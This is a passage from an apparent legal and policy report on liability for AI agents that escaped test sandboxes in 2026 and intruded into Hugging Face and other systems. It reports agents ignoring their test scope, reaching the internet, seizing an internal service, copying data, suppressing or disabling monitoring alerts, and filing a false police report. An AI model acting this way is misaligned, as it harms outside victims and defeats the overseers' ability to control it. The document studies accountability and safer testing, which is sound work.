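Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the test, but that should not defeat the claim. In California, people generally owe ordinary care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers, including strangers. Courts are less willing to make a defendant protect strangers from a third party, such as a burglar. OpenAI could hardly argue that its own agents are a third party, and section 1714.46 would make that argument even harder.

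Foreseeability also helps the plaintiff, because courts ask whether a general kind of harm was foreseeable. Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaws its agents used. By 7 July, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, so a jury could well find that a careful company would have kept the test offline until it had rebuilt the barrier. Anthropic had less warning before its first incident in April, and it could argue that Irregular, which ran the test environments, was at least partly to blame. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular may settle how they divide the damages, but it does not bind the victim.

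The type of loss is a much bigger obstacle, because courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to the gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles, which drove thousands of residents out of their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers, but the gas company did not have to compensate them because their premises were undamaged.

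The cost of a forensic investigation also looks like economic loss, especially if the intruder only copied data. Hugging Face could answer that agents altered a code repository and ran their own code on its machines, which is closer to property damage than anything the shops near Aliso Canyon suffered. It could also point to the reason for the rule. The judges in the gas case saw no sensible place to stop once they compensated one business for a local downturn, but a company whose servers were broken into is easy to distinguish from everyone else. This is a good argument, though courts disagree about whether altered data counts as damaged property. It is weaker for Hugging Face's customers who spent a day replacing passwords as a precaution, and very weak for companies that checked their systems after reading the news.

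In California, a victim's own carelessness also reduces the damages it can recover, in proportion to its share of the fault. The agents used some credentials that people had left exposed online, and in Anthropic's incidents Claude got in through weak passwords. Developers will certainly cite these lapses to reduce what they owe.

### Trespass to computers

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. American lawyers revived it in the 1990s against spam and web crawlers. The leading case in California is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his emails, but he got round the filters by using different computers.

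The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi. It held that the sender of an electronic message commits this tort only if the message damages the recipient's computer system or impairs its functioning. Intel's computers had worked normally throughout. Employees had lost time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the majority held that neither loss was an injury to the computers, and that money an owner spends to prevent damage does not itself count as damage.

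Running unauthorised code on another company's production machines is more serious than sending six emails. Hugging Face could argue that the agents used its processing capacity, or that it temporarily lost control of its machine. Copying a file without affecting the server's operation would probably fail the *Hamidi* test. Trespass also requires that the defendant intended to interfere with the property or knew that interference was practically certain, so the difficulty over OpenAI's intent arises here too.

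An older precedent favours Vanderbilt, the university with the overloaded news page. In 2000 a federal court ordered Bidder's Edge, which compared prices across auction sites, to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. These were only around 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge feared that other companies would copy the practice and overwhelm the site. The *Hamidi* court accepted that reasoning because the threat was to the computers themselves. Vanderbilt would need evidence that the agents' requests slowed its site or threatened to do so.

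### Is an unreleased model a product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts extend this protection to bystanders, so a victim doesn't need to have bought the product. But California's version, which dates from a 1963 case about a power tool, applies to products that a manufacturer places on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

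In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which is already on the market. The state's claims include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A plaintiff could make many of the same arguments about a prototype, but probably could not claim strict liability for a defective product, because a prototype has not been released.

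The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, a question American courts have not settled. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to any of the summer's events. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, though a court may presume some of this when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

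In a future incident involving a prototype, the manufacturer would escape liability if it proved that it had neither placed the prototype on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Putting it into service means first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has supplied it there before.

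A model that OpenAI tests only in the United States therefore falls outside the directive, even if its agents break into a server in Paris. It is less clear whether the directive covers a test run from an office in Dublin. OpenAI would argue that internal research is not the commercial use of a product. A claimant could cite a 2001 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the previous directive. In that case, a hospital had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys and ruined a kidney with it, and the hospital was liable even though the fluid had never left its premises. But unlike the hospital's patient, the victim of an escaped agent has not gone to the developer for a service.

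OpenAI's publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the July attack, without its usual cybersecurity filters. In a similar case after 9 December, the developer would presumably argue that it had put only the filtered version on the market. That argument seems right if the missing filters made the model dangerous, but not if customers' copies had the same defect.

Even if the model had been released, most of these victims would have no claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face. An individual can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but not if the data was used professionally. Copying a private file does not destroy or corrupt it, so the Hugging Face user whose file the agents downloaded would probably get nothing.

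### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for any harm its research still caused, and the outsiders would bear the losses.

Under American law, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts could apply this rule to advanced AI because some of the risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do.

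Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes the fullest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes treating both the training and the deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would cover much of what happens before release. His main argument is that strict liability gives developers better incentives than negligence does. A court judging negligence looks at precautions it can understand, such as whether the company installed a monitor, and may never consider whether the company should have built a less persistent model or run fewer tests. A developer that must pay for all the harm has a reason to consider those options.

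Weil adds a second proposal, for disasters so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. Courts would award extra, punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of risk. In simple terms, suppose an activity causes an ordinary, compensable harm *h* with probability *p*, and a catastrophe costing *H* with probability *q*. Ordinary damages make the developer expect to pay only *ph*. To make it expect the full cost, courts would add

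*D* = *qH* / *p*

to the award in each ordinary case, since *p*(*h* + *D*) = *ph* + *qH*. If a testing programme had a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a break-in like July's, *D* would be $100 million. The obvious weakness is that nobody knows *q*, and a tenfold error in it changes the award tenfold.

Developers have given Weil's premise some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

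Existing strict liability doctrine still fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The usual American test requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and the theft of credentials is not physical harm. It also requires the risk to persist when everyone takes reasonable care. The stronger the evidence that OpenAI overlooked warnings and resumed testing too soon, the harder it is to use this attack to show that reasonable care would have failed. Porcaro and Weil can point to possible future accidents at better-run laboratories, but a victim suing over the July attack would probably do better to argue negligence. Congress could also impose liability by statute, as the draft SAFE AI Act would for models' unintended actions.

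The main policy objection to strict liability is that it would discourage safety testing. If developers had to pay for the damage whenever a system escaped from a test, however careful they had been, they might test less and learn about the danger only after release.

The objection that strict liability discourages testing is weaker if the same rule applies after release. A developer that skips a test would then avoid paying for a possible escape during it, but would risk a larger bill when millions of customers use a model whose abilities it never measured. It would still have good reason to test, preferably on machines with no route to the internet. The objection is much stronger if liability is strict for tests but lax for released products, because that would penalise the developers who look for problems.

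Liability for accidents could discourage outside testers more than developers, because a university group or a small evaluation company bears the cost of an accident but receives little of the benefit when a developer fixes a dangerous model. One bad incident could bankrupt the tester. Making developers liable for accidents in tests of their models, unless the tester ignored agreed limits, would address most of this concern, but developers might then refuse to lend their models to outsiders.

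### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and includes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither law requires proof that OpenAI intended its agents to hack anyone.

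The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI was deceptive when it said publicly that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments secure enough to hold them. According to the state, the company broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards during testing and carried on despite evidence that its barriers were too weak. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

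To win on this point, California has to show that the assurances were likely to deceive the public. As a public prosecutor, it doesn't have to show that a customer relied on them and lost money. OpenAI's best reply would be that promises of "appropriate safeguards" are too general to be false, or that it described its systems honestly and they later failed. The outcome will depend on the exact wording of each statement and what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

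A public nuisance in California is an interference with a right that a community or a considerable number of people share. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) summarises the state's theory as one of danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's examples include power grids, hospital systems and banks. None of the known OpenAI incidents shut down any such services, and one attack on one company is not obviously a public injury. Attorney General Bonta therefore relies heavily on the risk of repetition. He cites later discoveries, including access to foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

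Bonta also uses OpenAI's own research against it. According to Boone, the company disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published findings that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. This is probably the state's most useful evidence for the nuisance claim, because it suggests that the danger is continuing and may be growing.

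California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

California wants orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution of improperly obtained money or property, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Barmann says the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list damages among the remedies. The penalties would go to public funds and the restitution to people from whom OpenAI had improperly taken money,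 so neither is designed to pay Hugging Face's investigators.

How much OpenAI could owe depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each misleading communication counted separately, the total could be enormous. A California appeals court used that method in 2022 and upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models might affect the company more than either penalty total.

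OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was targeting one company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", Barmann reports. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI had said the July incident did not affect its own customers' data or services, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

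Pusateri's complaint about fairness has some basis, given the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but it does little to help OpenAI legally. Common practice in an industry is some evidence of what is reasonable, though a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI can also hardly call a problem unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it.

### Other suits and inquiries

Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies a few days before Bonta filed. Their complaint also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks only for an injunction. It lists further incidents, including a false report by an AI agent to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote counts. The plaintiffs argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and must be stopped. A court would have to accept much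 more to grant that injunction than to order OpenAI to repair its sandbox.

Fifteen states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI at the start of August telling it to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that they also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests behind the breach until it could show that they were safe. That announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had not released it, and a product liability claim could fail for that reason.

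The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena on 24 August under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Montana is also investigating, and in September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. A US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, are making inquiries too.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may help the company defend itself. They would rather investigators ask about the test environment and management's decisions. They are right for most of the claims here, since negligence and unfair competition depend on what the company did. The agents' written reasoning is still useful evidence of what OpenAI could have discovered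 by reading it.

### A forensic bill and a volunteer's lost weekends

Suppose one Californian developer's AI agents affect two victims. The agents enter a software company's servers with a stolen password and copy some files, and the company pays forensic investigators $300,000. They also fill an open wiki with thousands of messages, and the volunteer who runs it spends 60 unpaid hours deleting them. Neither service goes down. Both victims sue in California.

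| Claim | Company with a $300,000 bill | Volunteer with 60 hours of clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Passes $5,000 easily; must prove intentional access | Probably below $5,000, and anyone may edit the wiki |
| CDAFA | Can claim the cost of checking its systems; must prove knowledge | No minimum loss, but permission and unpaid time are both problems |
| Negligence | Best claim; the economic loss rule is the main obstacle | Carelessness may be provable, but there is little or no financial loss |
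| Trespass to computers | Weak if the agents only copied files | Fails under *Hamidi* unless the traffic impaired the server |
| Product liability | Fails for an unreleased model | Fails for an unreleased model |
| Strict liability, if courts adopted it | No need to prove carelessness; the type of loss could still defeat it | Same, with little to recover |
| Unfair Competition Law | An order and possibly restitution, but no damages | An order, if the volunteer lost some money or property |

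At $40 an hour, the volunteer's time is worth $2,400, and it would take 125 hours to reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold. Even then, a court might not count unpaid time as a cost. The Act lets only the government add losses from related attacks on other computers, so the volunteer couldn't reach the threshold by adding the losses of a dozen other wikis with the same problem.

The company has a realistic chance of a settlement because its losses are documented, its negligence claim is respectable, and the developer would prefer not to hand over internal messages about the test. The volunteer has almost no bargaining power, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. If the real victim lived in Austria, as DSEwiki's host does, an Austrian court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, but the sum would be just as small.

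The volunteer would have a stronger case if the agents had evaded a block, as Power Ventures did. If the volunteer had paid even a modest bill for extra server capacity, that financial loss could be enough to seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law. Without such a bill, the volunteer depends largely on a public prosecutor taking up the case.

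## Do the rules on AI cover systems that are still being tested?

Hacking statutes and damages claims mostly apply after an intrusion. Laws written for AI could require precautions beforehand, but most of their duties begin when a developer releases a model, and nearly all the intrusions of 2026 happened before release or in closed tests. The EU's AI Act does not cover most testing before release. California and New York require large developers to plan for risks during development, but the developers write the plans themselves, and the plans need only address disasters far larger than anything that happened in 2026.

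### Why the duties begin at release

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) relates the Act to the EU's older product safety rules. Under such rules, a toymaker may experiment freely in its workshop but has to meet safety requirements once it supplies a toy to other people.

Release is a practical place to draw the line because it is a public event with a date, whereas a regulator can't easily see a company start one test among many thousands. Lawmakers also wanted to leave research alone, and the preamble to the EU AI Act states that the Act should not affect scientific research and development on a model before its release.

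The approach works if a product, such as a prototype toy, cannot hurt outsiders while it is being tested. An AI agent on a machine with internet access doesn't meet that condition, because it can reach strangers' computers on its first day of testing.

### The EU's exclusions for testing and research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the exclusion covers that model unless OpenAI's staff were already using it for other work.

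The exclusion fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well. That model was already public when OpenAI tested it in July, so if it was also on sale in the EU, the test did not come before release. OpenAI could again argue that the unfiltered version was a separate model, but the Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and removing the system's filters arguably doesn't change the model.

A separate exclusion covers systems and models built and used only for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work on developing or scaling up a product counts as product-oriented. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave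 so they can study it, but probably not a model that helps a company build its next product.

Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is not laboratory-scale, but it is clearly used for science. Even so, a company would struggle to describe a test as taking place under controlled conditions after hundreds of its agents had left the test environment.

Neither exclusion permits hacking. Under Article 2, pre-release testing must comply with other EU law, so national offences based on the directive on attacks against information systems still apply.

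### Tests in real-world conditions

The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent inside Hugging Face's servers is plainly operating in the real world, so the Act might apply from the moment the agent escapes.

The escape probably doesn't count as real-world testing under the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trying out software for sorting emergency patients would be one example. OpenAI planned its test inside a sandbox, and the escape was an accident.

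Even if a court disagreed, it would find few duties to enforce, because the testing conditions in the EU AI Act's *Article 60* don't cover an agent playing capture the flag. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on uses such as recruitment, education and border control. In July 2026, the EU widened the article through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to include AI in certain products that other safety laws already regulate. Developers of the systems covered must submit a test plan to a national authority and get its approval, though 30 days of silence normally counts as approval. They must also register the test and finish it within six months unless they give notice of an extension.

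Article 60 was designed to protect the people who take part in a trial, such as the hospital's patients. The EU AI Act's *Recital 141* emphasises their informed consent but does not address the consent of a company whose server the system might enter.

### How far the duties on general-purpose models reach back

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise the extra duties as evaluating the model, reducing its risks, protecting it against cyberattack and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

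The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, does cover models before release. According to Pistillo, companies that sign it must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and may continue developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable.

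These provisions are compatible if the developer eventually releases the model in the EU, because it then has to account for how it handled the risks before release, including during tests. If the developer never releases the model, as OpenAI planned for the research model in the Hugging Face attack, the Commission may have nothing to enforce. The Code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta refused in 2025.

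Pistillo argues that the Act may nevertheless cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". If that system contains the developer's own general-purpose model, the preamble treats the model as on the market too. A company whose engineers in Dublin write code with an unreleased model might therefore have to meet the full set of duties. But the preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, so the question remains open.

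Under Pistillo's reading, the rules would still not cover tests run before a company's staff start using a new model, which is when companies usually test one. Once staff are using the model, it would already be in service, so the company could not rely on the exclusion for testing when it runs later tests.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks.

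The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 therefore covers activity inside the lab that most of the AI Act does not. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", but running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test is use in the ordinary sense. Even if a company argued that testing is part of development, the test would not fall entirely outside the law, because a catastrophic risk can arise from the development, storage, use or deployment of a model.

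KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is much narrower. It appears in only one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, the one about models that deceive their developer, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. The evaluation OpenAI was running, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking.

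The harm threshold is a more serious limit. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

The threshold applies to the risk a developer has to plan for, so even a small accident can be evidence of a catastrophic risk. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached only 15 systems, but it also spread through a channel that strangers routinely use to install software. Anthropic could reasonably argue that this package was never likely to do such damage, but it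 would be harder to argue that a company testing hacking agents can ignore the possibility.

### Developers write their own rules

SB 53 does not specify how secure a sandbox must be. After the July attack, two state legislative committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Their background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists the law's main requirements as published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, none of which is a minimum standard for a test environment.

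The protection the law gives therefore depends on what each company promises. A version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* that predates the attack applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones. It states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default", and that the company "may" consult outside experts. Its categories for loss of control "remain exploratory", except those on self-improving AI.

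It would be hard to show that OpenAI broke these promises in July, because the agents were in a sandbox with restricted connections and got out through a flaw. A company that promised more, such as an independent check of every sandbox before a hacking test, would protect the public better but could be penalized if it missed a check. SB 53 therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but this does little to discourage vagueness because vague statements are seldom false.

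An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began, including a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but does not think the work is finished.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act did not apply to any of the summer's tests. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

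The amending bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It requires somewhat more precision, since a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

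New York also has a requirement that applies before release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer does not have to describe its tests, and the regulator does not inspect the developer's sandboxes before accepting the statement.

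### A mid-sized intrusion

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue tests an unreleased frontier model at its offices in California and New York in 2027. It plans to sell the model in Europe later and has signed the Code of Practice. The model's agents get out of the developer's network and into a payroll company's, where they copy staff records and destroy data worth $40 million. Thousands of people receive their wages two days late, but nobody is hurt.

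| Rule | Duty before or during the test | Effect of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on real-world testing | None: the system is not high-risk, and the developer planned a closed test | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks during development, under the Code | The developer should reassess the model before going further |
| SB 53: framework | Publish a plan that covers internal use, and follow it | A violation only if the developer departed from its plan or misdescribed it |
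| SB 53: transparency report on a new model | None until release | None |
| RAISE Act: framework | Publish a detailed plan, and follow it | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE Act: disclosure statement | File it before developing the model | None, unless the filed details have changed |

The loss is 4% of the $1 billion threshold. Twenty-five such intrusions would reach it only if they counted as a single incident. The threshold also covers damage to or loss of property, so it is doubtful whether the payroll company's bill for investigators would count.

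The intrusion is a serious crime if someone intended it and grounds for an expensive civil claim if someone was careless, but it does not necessarily break any law specific to AI.

### Government access before release

The US government also examines some models before the public can use them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a testing body within NIST access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice.

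Access thirty days before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development, because by then a developer has usually spent months training the model and testing its ability to hack. The research model in the Hugging Face attack would not have been reviewed at all, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. Making the access compulsory would not solve either problem.

Government testers also mainly examine what a model can do, whereas the July attack depended on a weakness in OpenAI's network. They might notice that a model is unusually persistent and warn its developer before the next round of tests. But they have to contain the model too, and some of the UK AI Security Institute's agents went beyond the limits of their test.

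### What a permission to test should contain

Penetration testers break into their clients' computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They have long experience of separating authorised attacks from crimes. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) recommends that both sides agree on written "rules of engagement" before a test. The rules identify which systems the testers may attack and which they must leave alone, name contacts on both sides, and define when to halt the test and how to resume it. The test leader and the client's senior management sign them.

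The signature has to come from someone with the right to give permission. In 2019 two penetration testers spent a night in jail after breaking into a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building, but the county owned it, and the county sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

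The 2026 evaluations lacked much of this. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation without internet access and set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company and did not stop. A human tester with those instructions would probably have stopped there, knowing that an unnamed business had not agreed to an attack. OpenAI's instructions limited its agents to one flaw in one program, but the agents ignored the limit and the network did not enforce it.

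A permission to test an AI agent should therefore contain everything in a penetration tester's rules, with some additions:

- Written consent from the owner of every system in scope. In a closed test, that is the developer or the evaluator. The tester should confirm that each target really belongs to the person consenting, and should give invented companies web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. This would have prevented the confusion between Irregular's fictional company and a real one.
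- A list of permitted systems, with everything else forbidden. The list belongs in the prompt as well as the contract, because the agent never sees the contract, and the network should block every other address.
- Proof of isolation. Someone should try every route out of the sandbox before the test begins. Anthropic concedes that careful checks of this kind would have helped to reveal the open connection sooner.
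- Conditions for stopping, and a named person with the power to stop the test. One condition should be any sign that an agent has reached a system outside the list, even an internal one. Under that rule, OpenAI would have halted ExploitGym on 27 June, when responders found agents moving through its network.
- A contact the agent can reach. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no way to report the attack.

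These terms would give staff less discretion to put off dealing with a warning during a test, though they would not make a misaligned agent obedient.

### Dividing responsibility with an outside evaluator

In the Anthropic cases, Irregular supplied the test environments and the fictional companies, while Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt. The prompt therefore included a factual claim about a network that Irregular ran, and neither company knew the claim was false. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them and says either could have caught it by reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

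SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers that train frontier models, so an evaluator that trains none has no duties under them. Lending a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. This is sensible because it makes outside testing easier, but it also means a model can run on another company's machines when neither law sets any standard for those machines.

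The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as its evaluator, was responsible for the harm. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by its evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and plans stricter checks on its suppliers.

Anthropic's approach is better for preventing accidents because each company knows something the other doesn't. The evaluator knows how its machines are connected, so the contract should require it to prove that they are isolated. The developer knows what the model can do and how it has misbehaved before, so it should warn the evaluator and refuse to start the test without proof of isolation. Both should watch the test as it runs, and either should be able to stop it without the other's agreement.

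The contract should also require someone to read the logs. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, calls logs that nobody examines "archaeology". It notes that the company that caused an intrusion often holds the best record of it. The firm advises businesses to check whether their contracts entitle them to a warning when an incident in an evaluator's environment reaches them. But the companies that Claude broke into had no contract with Irregular, so better contracts would have given them rights only if the terms expressly benefited outsiders.

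### Licensing dangerous research

American law on dangerous pathogens offers a different model, because it regulates research before anything leaves the laboratory. Under the select agent rules, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin, such as anthrax or the Ebola virus, must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. Registration covers particular agents, activities and places. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must write safety, security and emergency plans and rehearse them every year. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. Some experiments need separate approval, including certain attempts to make a pathogen resistant to drugs.

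A similar licence for hacking tests would fill the main gap in the AI statutes. It would cover models that the developer never planned to release, and would apply to evaluators as well as developers. Under such a licence, an inspector could have asked OpenAI in June why its agents controlled the package service, and could have forbidden further tests until the service was rebuilt.

The comparison has weaknesses. Officials can list pathogens by name, but they would have to decide which AI models are dangerous enough to need a licence, often before anyone has measured what the models can do. Biologists also have established containment standards, while there is no agreed equivalent for AI agents. And a licence would take a larger share of a small evaluator's budget than of OpenAI's. Regulators could reduce these problems by licensing the test environment instead of the model, and by requiring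 a licence only for tests in which agents without their usual safeguards attack computers.

Licences do not prevent every accident either. In 2015 the US military discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a registered Army laboratory in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it, directly or through others. Dugway's staff believed that radiation had killed the samples, but the treatment did not always work. Anthropic and Irregular similarly relied on a barrier that was not there. An inspector of AI tests would need to try the barrier as well as read the plan that describes it.

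### Does isolation spoil the test?

The main objection to stricter isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet to download tools, look up flaws and register accounts. A model tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with weak safeguards. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

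Many tests lose little when run in isolation. An agent doesn't need to reach outside systems to exploit the flaw in an ExploitGym program. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software packages into the sandbox beforehand instead of connecting it to a service that fetched them. Agents would have missed a few useful tools, and their scores might have been slightly lower. Under its framework, OpenAI already treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it can allow for lower scores.

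Some tests need something like the internet. Evaluators can build a closed imitation, with its own package registry, email service and companies, or find real organisations that agree in writing to be attacked. Both are expensive, and no imitation is complete. A capable model may also notice that it is in an imitation and behave better than it would on the real internet.

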